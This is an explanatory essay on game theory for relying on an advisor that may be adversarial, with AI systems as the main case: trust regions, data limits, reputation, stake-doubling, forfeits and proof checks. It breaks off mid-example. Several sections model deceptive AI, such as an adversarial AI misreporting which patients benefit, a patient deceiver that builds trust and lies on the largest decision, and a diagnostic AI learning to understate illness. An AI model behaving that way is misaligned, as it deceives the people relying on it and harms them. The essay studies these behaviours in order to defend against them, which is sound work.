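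The limits at 0.8 show why she discounts extreme reports. On 26 per cent of all occasions (0.8 × 0.326), the advisor is honest and its belief is below 0.33, by 0.16 on average. Lowering the limit slightly would help her on those occasions, but hurt her on the 10 per cent when an adversarial advisor uses the limit to mislead her and its true belief is above the limit, by 0.42 on average. The products, 0.26 × 0.16 and 0.10 × 0.42, are both about 0.042, so she gains nothing by moving the limit either way.

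The region depends little on the stakes in this example. Suppose a mistake is four times as harmful when the answer is yes. At an α of 0.8, the region moves only from 0.326–0.674 to 0.329–0.678. Dworczak and Smolin prove that it shifts in this direction. The user already leans heavily towards yes because a wrong no is so harmful, so her action changes less with her beliefs when yes is likely. She can therefore trust slightly higher reports.

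### Why she need not bind herself in advance

Suppose she considers her advisor 80 per cent likely to be honest and it reports 0.10. She should act on 0.33 because 80 per cent was her estimate before the report, and an extreme report should lower that estimate.

Dworczak and Smolin show that the cautious rule is also the correct Bayesian response to one particular adversarial strategy. In the example, an adversarial advisor that believes yes is more likely could spread its reports between 0 and 0.33, sending each one more often the further it lies below 0.33. A report of 0.30 would then come from an honest advisor 94 per cent of the time, a report of 0.10 would do so 65 per cent of the time, and a report of 0 only 57 per cent of the time. When a low report comes from an adversarial advisor, its true belief averages 0.75. After hearing 0.10, she should therefore believe

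0.65 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.75 = 0.33.

The same calculation for a report of 0.30 or 0 also gives 0.33. An adversarial advisor can do more damage with a report outside the region, so only honest advisors give reports inside it, and she can believe those reports completely.

As with the doors, the user's average loss would still be 0.225 if she knew the adversarial advisor's strategy in advance. This is because of the minimax property, which means that the order of choosing makes no difference in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The user has no reason to abandon her rule after hearing a report, so she gains nothing by binding herself to it. Dworczak and Smolin still advise organisations to write the rule down beforehand, because they think safe use of AI needs a fixed procedure rather than case-by-case judgement.

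Here the advisor conveys its moderate beliefs exactly but not its extreme ones, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's model an advisor with a known bias can convey only vague messages. Dworczak and Smolin point out that Alonso and Padró i Miquel found a similar interval in a 2025 model of public opinion, in which two interested parties replace some of the news with their own messages, one to push beliefs up and the other to push them down. A user who faces partisan advisors on both sides may therefore have reason to cap extreme reports even if nobody is trying to hurt her.

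### How much information to give the AI

A user can also limit the information the AI gets. In *Friend or Foe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang model how much data a designer should give an AI that decides which patients to treat. Treatment is again worth 1 to the designer if it helps and −1 if it harms, but she does not know how the data relate to who would benefit.

The first version, from September 2025, shows what can go wrong. Out of 100 patients, 40 would benefit from treatment. The AI receives an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 60 and 40, and the smaller group contains exactly those who would benefit. An honest AI reports this, and the designer gains 40. An adversarial AI reports that two thirds of the larger group would benefit and nobody in the smaller group would. This also adds up to 40 patients, which matches her records, so she cannot detect the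 lie. She treats all 60 people in the larger group, helps none of them and loses 60.

The quotas in the June 2026 revision limit this damage. If the designer fixes the number of treated patients at 40, she can lose at most 40 to an adversarial AI. But Fudenberg and Liang find that such quotas do not improve the tradeoff between her best and worst possible results. As long as the data might reveal everything about who benefits, each unit she adds to her best possible result takes one unit from her worst. A lower quota therefore reduces both her possible loss and her possible gain.

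She can do better by restricting what the data reveal about patients. When fewer than half of a group would benefit from treatment, she should let the data identify patients who are certain to benefit, because an honest AI needs that information to choose whom to treat. But she may want to limit how well the data identify patients who would be harmed, because an adversarial AI would use that information to find the people it could hurt most. When more than half would benefit, she would treat everyone by default and needs the AI to pick out the exceptions. She should then let the data identify patients who are certain to be harmed, but may want to limit how well they identify patients who would benefit.

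The example is easier to follow with 900 patients, of whom 400 would benefit. The designer weights the worst case at 5/8 and the best case at 3/8. If she sets no limit on the data and has 400 patients treated, she gains 400 at best and loses 400 at worst. Her weighted score is −100, which is worse than the 0 she would score by treating nobody.

Now suppose she chooses data that can never single out patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting. At most 150 patients can then stand out as certain to benefit, because the other 750 must each have at least a one-in-three chance, which accounts for the remaining 250 of the 400 who benefit. She has 150 patients treated. At best all of them benefit and she gains 150. At worst 50 benefit and 100 come to harm, so she loses 50. Her weighted score is 3/8 × 150 − 5/8 × 50 = 25. She now risks 1 for every 3 she might gain, so the AI is worth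 using as long as her weight on the worst case is below 3/4. Without the limit on the data, that weight would have to be below 1/2.

It is harder to see how a hospital would find such data. The designer must know that an attribute cannot reveal too much about who would be harmed, but the model assumes she does not know how attributes relate to harm. Fudenberg and Liang let her choose these limits freely and leave deriving them from real data to later work.

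The weights combine uncertainty about the AI with uncertainty about the data, so they are not probabilities that the AI is honest. The best case assumes an aligned AI and data that are as useful as they could be. The worst case assumes an adversarial AI and data that suit its purpose as well as they could. A designer might be quite sure of her AI and still doubt that the data contain anything useful. Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge this and suggest separating the two kinds of uncertainty in future work.

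### If the user is wrong about α or the advisor's knowledge

The trust region depends on α, which the user may have misjudged. In the two-state case, if she believes α is 0.9 and uses the region from 0.24 to 0.76, but α is really 0.6, her average loss could be as high as 0.285, which is worse than ignoring the advisor. If she instead uses the narrower region for 0.6 when α is really 0.9, her average loss is at most 0.232. Underestimating α wastes some good advice but never leaves her worse off than having no advisor, because any rule that is safe at a low α is at least as good at a higher one. A cautious user who can only place α within a range should therefore use the lowest value in that range.

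In this model, α is the probability that the advisor always tells the truth. An advisor that tells the truth about 99 questions and lies about the hundredth counts as misaligned, so a high rate of correct answers does not by itself justify a high α.

She also has to know how good an honest advisor's information would be. The following regions all use an α of 0.8.

| What an honest advisor believes | Trust region |
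|---|---|
| Anything from 0.25 to 0.75, equally likely | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Always 0 or 1, and always right | 0.20 to 0.80 |

Extreme reports deserve more weight when they come from an advisor that would often have good reason to make them. If the decision maker applied the middle region to the weakest of these advisors, she would lose more than three quarters of the small benefit it could guarantee her. The assumption that she knows how well informed an advisor's honest reports would be may be the harder one to satisfy with a new AI system, since she would need to know this before she knew whether its reports were honest.

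### Whether to plan for the worst

The cost of planning for the worst depends on how the user's advisors actually go wrong.

Suppose α is 0.8 and the other 20 per cent of advisors are broken, each reporting a random number between 0 and 1. A user who knew this should move every report one fifth of the way towards 0.5, so that 0.95 becomes 0.86. She would have no reason to cap extreme reports. The table compares average losses under the one-fifth adjustment and three other rules.

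| Rule | If the other advisors are broken | If they are adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore all advice | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Believe every report | 0.200 | 0.283 |
| Move every report a fifth of the way to 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.258 |
| Use the trust region | 0.206 | 0.225 |

Compared with moving every report a fifth of the way, the trust region in this example leaves her about 0.01 worse off if the dishonest advisors are merely broken and about 0.03 better off if they are adversarial. It does better overall as long as more than about 23 per cent of the dishonest advisors are adversarial.

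Discounting extreme reports is a mistake with some other kinds of bad advisor. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a judge who has some information of her own and must choose between an expert's report and a quack's. Under the paper's assumptions, the quack sends moderate reports more often than a truthful expert would, because the judge is likely to find them plausible. She therefore leans towards the more extreme report, but still chooses the more moderate one when her own information points to the middle. A user who applied a trust region here would be most sceptical of the reports that are more likely to be genuine.

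The main alternative is to assign probabilities to the ways an adviser might go wrong and choose the option with the highest expected payoff. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They observe that people routinely rely on agents whose aims differ from their own, such as financial advisers who charge fees, because the agents' competence makes up for the difference. In their account, a user weighs an agent's values against its accuracy and its reach, meaning the options it has that the user lacks.

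In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If the user always opens it, she gets 2 on average. She could instead delegate the decision to an agent who has learned one of the two values that are not in the box, but who values every outcome either 4 higher or 3 lower than she does, with equal probability. They conclude that the user should decide for herself, and delegating would indeed give her less, an average of 1.92 over the twelve equally likely cases.

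Extending the example shows how much depends on what she assumes about bad agents. If the agent shared her aims exactly, she would average 2.33. If she thinks he either shares them or has the distorted aims just described, delegating is better whenever the probability that he shares them is above 20 per cent. If she fears instead that he may want her to do as badly as possible, Dworczak and Smolin's threshold for accepting or rejecting applies, with G at 2.33 and L at 0.33, and she needs to be more than 87.5 per cent sure that he shares her aims. When the probability is between 20 and 87.5 per cent, worst-case reasoning leads her to reject an agent who would help her on average if his aims were at worst distorted.

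The options open to an agent can matter even more than its aims. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, the user has access to three boxes, and the agent has access to the same three and two better ones. If each available box is equally likely to be chosen, she averages 0.67 by choosing herself and 1.9 by letting him choose, so she could pay him a fee of 1 and still come out ahead. Even an agent trying to minimise her payoff would be worth using if his worst option were better than her best. But they also prove that a user willing to hand over every possible decision must agree with the agent's preferences once she learns his beliefs and values.

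Choosing by expected payoff makes the most sense when the user knows something about how her advisors fail. If most bad advice comes from fees, faulty data or a mistaken objective, the worst case will seldom occur, and planning for it can mean giving up a lot of good advice. This is especially true when she has only two options, because she cannot protect herself by following the advice partway. The case for expected payoffs is much weaker when an advisor can anticipate her rule. Suppose she expects random errors and so moves every report a fifth of the way to 0.5. An adversarial advisor then has a reason to report 0 or 1 every time, and her probabilities don't account for this because they assume that advisors do not respond to what she does.

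Both sides use Bayes' rule, since the trust region is the best response to one belief about how a bad advisor behaves. They disagree about where that belief should come from. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a user could learn from experience by delegating some decisions, making others herself and comparing the results. This led to the best policy in preliminary simulations, but only ones where each choice had a fixed average payoff. They also warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

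## Judging a track record when a deceiver can wait

A user who consults the same advisor repeatedly can check how its earlier advice turned out. But a patient deceiver gives good advice for as long as it needs the user's trust, so its record can look exactly like an honest advisor's until it lies. A short record would expose a less patient deceiver that did harm at every opportunity.

During the Second World War, German counter-intelligence took over radio transmitters belonging to the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept sending reports to Moscow. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) recounts that the early reports included accurate and important information, presumably so that Moscow would believe a false one at a decisive moment. The paper also retells an anecdote about a waiter called Vincent. When the first guest at a large table chose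 a starter, he would say it was not at its best that evening and suggest a cheaper one, and later he would recommend the most expensive wine.

The economist Joel Sobel's model of cheap talk with Crawford assumes that the user knows the advisor's bias. A few years later, his *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) considered unknown motives, modelling someone who must decide whether to trust another person who can show reliability only through actions. An advisor becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, so even an enemy has a reason to be helpful for a while. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) summarises the result as partnerships that last until someone cashes in. An enemy does this when a decision is large enough to be worth more than the trust it will lose.

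### A small decision, then a large one

The following new game illustrates Sobel's idea with invented stakes. It has two rounds, with a stake of 1 in the first and 5 in the second. In each round, the advisor names one of many investments, and the user decides whether to buy it. If she buys, she gains the stake when the investment is good and loses it when the investment is bad. If she doesn't buy, she gets zero. She cannot bet against the advice. An honest advisor always names a good investment. An adversarial advisor gains whatever she loses and loses whatever she gains. After each round, she finds out whether the advice was good.

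The second round is the last, so an adversarial advisor lies in it if the person it advises might listen. If she believes by then that the advisor is honest with probability p, her expected gain from following its advice is 5p − 5(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 1/2.

Suppose she starts with a probability α = 0.6 that the advisor is honest. If an adversarial advisor lies in the first round, it gains 1 but exposes itself, so she stays out of the second round and it gains nothing more. If it tells the truth first, it loses 1. Both types of advisor would have told the truth, so she learns nothing, still puts the probability of honesty at 0.6, and follows the second recommendation. The adversarial advisor then gains 5, for a total of 4 instead of 1, so it waits until the second round to lie.

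She should follow both recommendations even if she foresees all this, because she gains 1 for certain in the first round and 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 on average in the second.

With other stakes, suppose she trusts an adversarial advisor in both rounds. It gains the first stake if it lies at once, and the second stake minus the first if it waits, so it waits when the second stake is more than twice the first. If the stakes were 1 and 1.5, it would lie at once, and a single piece of good advice would prove the advisor honest.

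If α is 0.4 and an adversarial advisor always tells the truth in the first round, she will still think it only 40 per cent likely to be honest and will stay out of the second, so the advisor gives up 1 and gains nothing. Always lying in the first round doesn't work either, because good advice would then prove honesty. The advisor could do better by telling the truth, giving up 1 to gain her complete trust and then using it to take 5.

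In equilibrium, it therefore tells the truth in the first round with some probability q. After good advice, the probability that the advisor is honest is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6q),

which equals 1/2 when q is 2/3. At that value she is indifferent between following the second recommendation and keeping out. If q were higher, she would keep out, and the advisor would do better to lie at once. If q were lower, she would always follow, and it would do better to wait.

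The advisor must also be indifferent between lying at once and waiting, or it would not mix the two. Its payoff from lying at once is 1. If it waits, it gets −1 at first and then 5 if she follows its advice. If she follows with probability r, the two options have equal expected payoffs when −1 + 5r = 1, so r is 2/5.

The first recommendation is then good with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8. Following it gains her 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, even though the advisor is probably adversarial. With only one round, she should ignore the same advisor, because an adversarial one would have no reason to give good advice.

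| α | Chance that an adversarial advisor tells the truth first | Chance that the first advice is good | Chance that the user follows the second recommendation after good advice | Her average gain over both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43% | 60% | 40% | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 80% | 40% | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.0 |

When α is between 1/4 and 1/2, the first recommendation is good with probability 2α. She can therefore benefit from an advisor whose chance of being honest is above one in four, compared with one in two if they met only once. The drawback is that in the second round she gains nothing on average and turns down an honest advisor three times in five.

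### How little doubt a reputation needs

A small chance of honesty has more effect in a longer relationship. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, analyzed this effect in a model of a company with a monopoly in many markets. One rival after another decides whether to enter. The company loses 1 if it fights a rival that enters, gets nothing if it gives way, and earns more than 1 if the rival stays out.

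If everybody knows these payoffs, threatening to fight is useless. The company won't fight the last rival, because no rivals are left to deter, so the last rival enters regardless of what happened earlier. The company then has nothing to gain by fighting the second-last rival either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier rival, back to the first.

Kreps and Wilson add a small doubt about whether the company enjoys fighting. Suppose rivals think there is a 10 per cent chance that it does, and each rival gains 1/2 if the company gives way and loses 1/2 if it fights. In their equilibrium, a rival that faces the company when n markets remain stays out if it puts that chance above (1/2)ⁿ. With 100 markets, nobody enters the first 97. A company that didn't enjoy fighting would still have fought almost any of those rivals, because giving way once would have revealed its type. It would sometimes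 give way only once four markets remained, and the first rival enters when three remain.

This carries over to advice only if the deceiver loses little by giving good advice compared with what it gains from the resulting trust. A purely adversarial advisor facing a series of equally large decisions has no reason to wait, because it loses as much from each good recommendation as it would gain from a lie. But a partisan advisor may wait even when the stakes never change.

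Salonen and Wiberg give an example in which a board, such as a trade union's, fills a post for five terms. The safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each term. The able candidate is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows the opposite one, and the board thinks he has a two-thirds chance of preferring the opposite one. For a single term, the board should appoint the safe candidate. Over five terms, it appoints the able candidate at least four times. If he prefers the opposite policy, he still follows the board's for the first three terms because he values the post. He follows it with probability one half in the fourth term, and follows his own policy in the fifth if he still holds the post.

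The board benefits from the partisan's pretence. In Salonen and Wiberg's equilibrium, the board receives an average of 3.875 over the five terms when the able candidate is a partisan. If it had known this from the start, it would have appointed the safe candidate every time and received 2.5. Salonen and Wiberg conclude that the board is happy not to know. A user whose advisor behaves well only to keep her business might likewise lose by exposing it early, provided she can limit what it takes from her at the end.

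### When honest advisors make mistakes

A single lie exposed the deceiver in the two-round game because honest advisors never erred, but real honest advisors sometimes do. Benabou and Laroque's 1992 paper, *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, extends Sobel's model to people who make public announcements based on inside information. That information is sometimes wrong, so the public can't be sure whether a false announcement was a lie or a mistake. Benabou and Laroque find that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without anyone ever fully finding them out.

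Because honest advisors also make mistakes, a deceiver's false reports are harder to detect. Suppose an honest advisor is right 90 per cent of the time, and a deceiver with the same information reverses its report one time in five. The deceiver is right when it truthfully reports a correct belief or reverses a mistaken one, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Each correct report multiplies the odds that the advisor is honest by 0.90/0.74, or about 1.22, and ten in a row multiply them by about 7. Each error multiplies them by 0.10/0.26, or about 0.38, which cancels roughly five correct reports.

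If the advisor is this deceiver, the odds of honesty fall by a factor of ten about every 22 reports, so a user who keeps count will detect it fairly soon. If it lies only one time in fifty, it is right 88.4 per cent of the time, and the same fall takes about 1,700 reports, more than most users will ever have.

A user who only counts errors also can't tell whether they fell on large or small decisions. Suppose she makes four decisions with a stake of 1 for every decision with a stake of 10, and gains or loses the stake as before. If the deceiver chooses at random which fifth of its reports to reverse, following it gains her an average of 6.72 over the five decisions. If it lies only on the large decision, it is still right 74 per cent of the time, but she loses an average of 4.8. She should therefore record her gains and losses as well as whether each answer was right.

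A deceiver that waits for one large decision can't be detected beforehand from either kind of record. Until that decision, it reports exactly what an honest advisor with the same information would report, so neither ten correct reports nor a hundred would change the odds that the advisor is honest.

Most users won't know which kind of deceiver to expect. Suppose half of all advisors are honest, a quarter lie one time in five, and a quarter wait to lie. After ten correct reports, the probability that the advisor is honest rises from 0.50 to 0.64. More correct reports can never raise it above 0.67, because they can't rule out a deceiver who is still waiting. If all the deceivers had been frequent liars, the same ten reports would have raised it to 0.88.

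Benabou and Laroque suggest that regulators may have to restrict insiders' trading when the public cannot easily verify whether insiders tell the truth. An insider who cannot trade on the effect of an announcement has much less reason to lie in it, so this remedy does not depend on the public getting better at judging track records.

### An experiment with one important decision

Ettinger and Jehiel tested whether people wait in this way and whether others expect it. They ran 23 sessions in a Paris laboratory between 2007 and 2019, with 417 participants, most of them students. In each period of their game, the answer was 0 or 1 with equal probability. The advisor knew the answer and either reported it truthfully or lied. The user chose a number between 0 and 1, earned more the closer it was to the answer, and then learned whether the advisor had told the truth. The standard version had twenty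 periods, and the fifth counted five times as much as any other.

One advisor in five was a computer program that always told the truth. The rest were participants who earned more the further the user's number was from the answer. Users knew the proportion of programs and that human advisors lied about half the time, but the experimenters did not tell them what human advisors were paid for. To keep the lying rate near one half, the software allotted each human advisor 9, 10 or 11 false messages over the twenty periods, and the advisor chose when to use them.

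In equilibrium, only 14 per cent of human advisors would tell the truth four times and lie in the fifth period. If many more did so, users would believe the first four messages and distrust the fifth, and waiting would no longer be worthwhile. A human advisor would have a 48 per cent chance of lying in the first period, when users are still doubtful and a lie gains less but requires no waiting.

In the experiment, 28 per cent waited before lying, twice the predicted share. Over the first five periods, advisors who waited earned an average of 361 points, compared with 292 for those who lied sooner, although the two groups should earn the same in equilibrium.

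Users who had seen a lie responded sensibly, choosing numbers close to 0.5 and largely ignoring the advisor. Among users who had seen no lie, the average distance between the message and the chosen number fell slowly from 0.33 in the first period to about 0.29 in the fifth. In equilibrium it would have fallen to 0.08 by the fourth period and then jumped to 0.35 in the fifth. These users were therefore too suspicious of the early messages, most of which mattered little, and did not become more suspicious in the fifth period, when the message mattered more.

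The proportions show how bad that mistake was. Programs made up 20 per cent of advisors, and humans who waited made up about 22 per cent (28 per cent of the remaining 80). After four true messages, the fifth was about as likely to be false as true, so the best response was to choose a number near 0.5. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) note in an earlier draft that waiting deceivers could never outnumber truthful advisors if users understood what was happening. If deceivers were the majority, users would tend to disbelieve the fifth message, and a deceiver would do better by telling the truth.

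Among users who had seen four true messages, 57 per cent never lowered their trust in the advisor over the five periods. Another 24 per cent grew more trusting for four periods and then trusted it less in the fifth. This second group could expect an average of 695 points over the five periods, compared with 615 for the first.

Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by what they call coarse reasoning. A coarse user knows that human advisors lie half the time and assumes that they have the same 50 per cent chance of lying in every period. Each true message therefore doubles her odds that the advisor is a program. She starts by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that it is, and this rises to 33, 50, 67 and finally 80 per cent after the fourth true message. She then thinks the fifth message has only a 10 per cent chance of being false, when the real chance is about 50 per cent. Her arithmetic is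 correct, but she wrongly assumes that a deceiver is equally likely to lie in every period, when it actually chooses when to lie.

In Ettinger and Jehiel's model, three quarters of participants on both sides reason coarsely and one quarter think strategically. Coarse advisors lie at random, and strategic ones wait. The model predicts that about 27 per cent of advisors will wait, which is close to the share who did. Ettinger and Jehiel chose the one-quarter figure to fit that result, so the variants of the game are a better test of the model.

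| Version | Predicted share waiting in equilibrium | Observed share waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14% | 28% |
| One advisor in ten is a program | 7.5% | 25% |
| Fifth period counts ten times as much | 18% | 19% |
| Users know what human advisors are paid for | 14% | 19% |
| Game ends after the fifth period | 14% | 5% |

The coarse model predicts 27 per cent in each of the first four versions, and it is much more accurate than equilibrium when programs are rare. When the fifth period counts ten times as much, equilibrium predicts the share almost exactly, but it also implies that waiting should become more common than in the standard game, and waiting became less common. Neither theory explains the last version, in which advisors seem to have lied at random. Ettinger and Jehiel acknowledge that their account does not fit it.

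Telling users about the advisors' pay changed little in the first two games. This counts against the objection that the standard instructions encouraged the coarse calculation because users knew almost nothing about human advisors except the lying rate. After those games, users learned quickly, and advisors no longer earned noticeably more by waiting than by lying early.

Being deceived seems to have taught users more than practice did. In the last two games of the standard sessions, 30 per cent of users who had met a waiting deceiver drew back in the fifth period, compared with 3 per cent of those who had not. The groups are small, but the difference suggests that users with a long history of good advice may be the least prepared for a waiting deceiver.

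### Raising the stakes gradually

A user who can decide how much to stake on each recommendation can make waiting unprofitable for a deceiver. Suppose she has 6 to stake in total, α is 0.6, honest advisors are always right, and she follows each recommendation until she catches a lie. An honest advisor earns her 6 however she divides the money, but the division determines how much an adversarial advisor can take.

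| Stakes, in order | Most she can lose overall to an adversarial advisor | Her average gain if it takes that much |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1, 5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 3, 3 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 2, 4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 0.86, 1.71, 3.43 | 0.86 | 3.3 |

The best plan for the person taking advice is to double her stake each round. With stakes of 1, 2, 4 and 8, if a deceiver lies in the last round, she loses 8 after gaining 7 from its earlier good advice. She ends up down by exactly 1 whichever round it lies in. An honest advisor would gain her 15, so the plan is worth following if α, the probability that the advisor is honest, is above 1/16. With n rounds the threshold is (1/2)ⁿ, the same as in Kreps and Wilson's numerical example of the monopolist.

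This limit holds whatever the advisor wants, because it depends only on her own gains and losses. Even a partisan advisor that gives up nothing by being helpful can make her lose at most 1.

A tiny trial followed by full trust does not work. If she stakes 0.01 and then 6, an adversarial advisor will tell the truth about the first to win her trust for the second. Test questions whose answers she already knows have the same weakness, since a correct answer gains her nothing and the deceiver loses nothing by giving it.

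*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) has a related result, although there the decision-maker has the hidden bias and the advisor has to decide whether to trust her. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes start small and grow. The larger the conflict, the smaller the first stake and the faster the growth. Both sides prefer to spread the total stakes over as many decisions as possible. The stakes rise at a rate that leaves a biased decision-maker indifferent in every period between revealing her bias and hiding it a little longer, as the doubling plan does for an adversarial advisor.

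The plan requires the user to know the outcome of each decision before she makes the next, larger one. A patient choosing a treatment whose effects appear ten years later cannot use it. Someone whose most important decision comes first, or who cannot control how large her decisions are, cannot use it either. A plan that allows for only one big decision also stops protecting the user if a much bigger one comes at the end.

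Honest mistakes cause a different problem. If an honest advisor is right 90 per cent of the time and she dismisses it after one error, she has a 61 per cent chance of dismissing it before the tenth and largest decision. If she forgives errors, a deceiver can pass off lies as honest mistakes, as Benabou and Laroque describe. Raising the stakes more slowly after an error is a reasonable compromise, but the simple limit on her losses no longer holds.

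### Reading the record before a large decision

When the user can't set the stakes, she can still consider what a deceiver would have done so far. If a deceiver would have given the same good advice, the record is no reason to trust the advisor more or less. A user who started with a 0.6 probability that the advisor is honest, and has since seen ten pieces of such advice, should still act on 0.6, which is high enough for many decisions.

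Good advice is strong evidence of honesty when a deceiver would have had to give up a lot to provide it. In the equilibrium of Ettinger and Jehiel's game, every human advisor has lied by the end of the fifth period, so a user who has heard only the truth in all five can trust the advisor completely from then on. Real users can rarely be so sure that the largest decision has passed. They may also misjudge which decision matters most to the deceiver, as when a guest hears Vincent's advice about the starter without knowing that he is thinking about the wine.

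The largest decision so far calls for the most suspicion because a deceiver gains most from lying about it. But good advice is also worth most there, so refusing it can waste most of the value of having an honest advisor. In the two-round game with an α of 0.6, the user should follow the advice on the large decision even though every adversarial advisor lies about it. If she always refused, an adversarial advisor would lie about the small decision instead of waiting.

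A fixed threshold for suspicion also gives a deceiver reason to lie just below it. If a bank double-checks every recommendation above a million, the deceiver can lie about one worth 990,000. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe a similar problem with an adversary known to be hostile. Their spy may have a source of secret intelligence and, if so, holds back from using it so that the target will think the spy ignorant and act more openly. There are no lies or broken promises for the target to notice, and a quiet period may mean only that the spy is waiting for a better opportunity.

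## What evidence can show that an advisor is honest

If a user has no track record to go on, or only one that a patient deceiver would have matched, she can look for other evidence. Asking the advisor whether it is on her side won't help, because a deceptive advisor can say yes as easily as an honest one. A friendly tone or a statement of principles doesn't help either if both kinds of advisor can produce it equally easily.

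*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) finds the same problem among AI programs that advertise their abilities to other programs. Any provider can publish any claim at no cost, so a program choosing between providers has to treat them all as average. Suppose 30 per cent of providers succeed at 95 per cent of their tasks, and the rest succeed at 60 per cent. The choosing program should expect a success rate of 70.5 per cent from any provider, whatever it advertises. Claims become informative when an unreliable provider would lose more by keeping up a false claim than it would gain by making it.

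### Making dishonesty expensive

An advisor can take on such a cost by agreeing in advance to a penalty. Suppose a broker offers to pay his client a penalty, F, if the fund he recommends loses money. In this invented example, the funds an honest broker recommends lose money one time in ten, and he gains 2 when his client follows his recommendation. A partisan broker gains 5 if his client buys one particular fund, which loses money six times in ten, and nothing if she buys anything else.

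If she follows the advice, the honest broker gets 2 − 0.1F on average and the partisan gets 5 − 0.6F. The honest broker is willing to offer any forfeit below 20, while the partisan loses by offering one above 8.3. An offer to forfeit 10 therefore shows that the broker is honest. In general, if B is what each type gains from being followed and f is how often it would have to pay, a forfeit separates them when

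B(deceptive) / f(deceptive) < F < B(honest) / f(honest).

| Partisan's gain | How often honest advice fails | Forfeits that separate the types |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 8.3 to 20 |
| 5 | 20% | 8.3 to 10 |
| 5 | 30% | None |
| 15 | 10% | None |

In the third row, honest brokers make so many mistakes that they can't accept a forfeit large enough to deter a partisan. In the last row, the partisan has too much to gain to be deterred, like the adversarial advisor that gives up the great prize to lead the user into a trap.

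A forfeit also works only if whoever pays it minds the loss. A language model has no money, so the company that supplies it would have to pay. A warranty from the company is good evidence of what the company believes about the model, but much weaker evidence of the model's aims if the company can't see those either.

### Reasons, questions and proofs

A user can get a similar effect by checking the advisor's reasons. Suppose a deceptive advisor gains 5 if she accepts a false reason and loses 20 if she discovers it is false, because she then stops listening. Lying benefits the advisor on average only if the chance of discovery is below 5/(5 + 20), or 20 per cent. She could deter lying by checking one reason in four, as long as the advisor can't predict which. An advisor that expects no further dealings with her has little to lose, though, and may lie even if she checks most of what it says.

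True reasons can also mislead someone seeking advice. An advisor that wants her to take a drug can cite three sound studies and leave out a fourth that found a serious side effect. Every statement would hold up if she checked it. If she then asks whether any study found harm, the advisor has to mention the fourth study or deny that it exists, and she can check a denial.

Suppose each follow-up question has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a deceptive advisor and a 2 per cent chance of catching an honest one in a mistake that looks like a lie. A deceptive advisor has a 0.8⁵, or 0.33, probability of passing five questions, and an honest one has a 0.98⁵, or 0.90, probability. If α, the probability that the advisor is honest, was 0.60 before the questions, it is 0.81 after five satisfactory answers. This calculation assumes that each question has an independent chance of exposing a deceptive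 advisor. An advisor that knows far more than the user may be able to choose a lie whose consequences she can't look up, and five questions about that lie would provide little more evidence than one.

The quality of an answer used to be some evidence that it could be trusted, because a detailed and well-organised report took a person days to write. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI systems weaken this evidence because their output can look competent without being accurate, so the user has to check it.

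If she can follow a complete proof of the advice, she doesn't need to trust anyone. A correct proof from an adversarial advisor is as good as one from an honest advisor, so she can base her decision on it without learning much about α, the probability that the advisor is honest. She may learn more about α when the advisor offers no proof. Suppose α is 0.6, an honest advisor can prove its advice 80 per cent of the time, and a deceptive one, whose advice is bad, never can. If the advisor offers no proof, α falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.40), or 0.23. On a subject where honest advisors can prove their advice only 30 per cent of the time, α falls only to 0.51.

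Treating silence as bad news can harm people who have good reasons to keep quiet. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an AI works for a defender who faces an attacker. The AI knows whether the defender is strong or weak and can publish proof of strength. Because the AI could publish proof, the attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The AI can't protect weak defenders by also keeping quiet about strong ones, because silence would cut a strong defender's payoff from 3 to 0. On average, the defender does worse than with no AI, unless the AI can commit in advance to revealing nothing. An honest advisor with a duty of confidentiality faces a similar problem when its user expects proof.

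### A worked check of a signalling game

*AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation* (Swaminathan and Danks, 2024) is about AI systems that learn to work around their users. In its example, a doctor who enjoys operating tends to judge patients sicker than they are. A diagnostic program rewarded for the accuracy of the final diagnosis would learn to understate how sick patients are, because she predictably adjusts upwards. The appendix supports the argument with a game between a user and an AI that is honest with probability 0.6 and deceptive otherwise.

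The AI gives the user either plain data or data with a recommendation, and she chooses between two responses, "trusting" (R1) and "wary" (R2). The trusting response is always better for her if the AI is honest, and the wary one is always better if it is deceptive. Each cell below lists the payoff if she is trusting, then the payoff if she is wary.

| AI's type and message | AI's payoff | User's payoff |
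|---|---|---|
| Honest, plain data | 2 / 0.5 | 2 / 0 |
| Honest, recommendation | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.2 |
| Deceptive, plain data | 1 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.4 |
| Deceptive, recommendation | 0.4 / 0.7 | 0.4 / 0.6 |

Swaminathan and Danks look for an equilibrium in which both types of AI mix their messages. Each type must then expect the same payoff from either message. Let x be the probability that the user is trusting after plain data, and y the probability that she is trusting after a recommendation. The two conditions are

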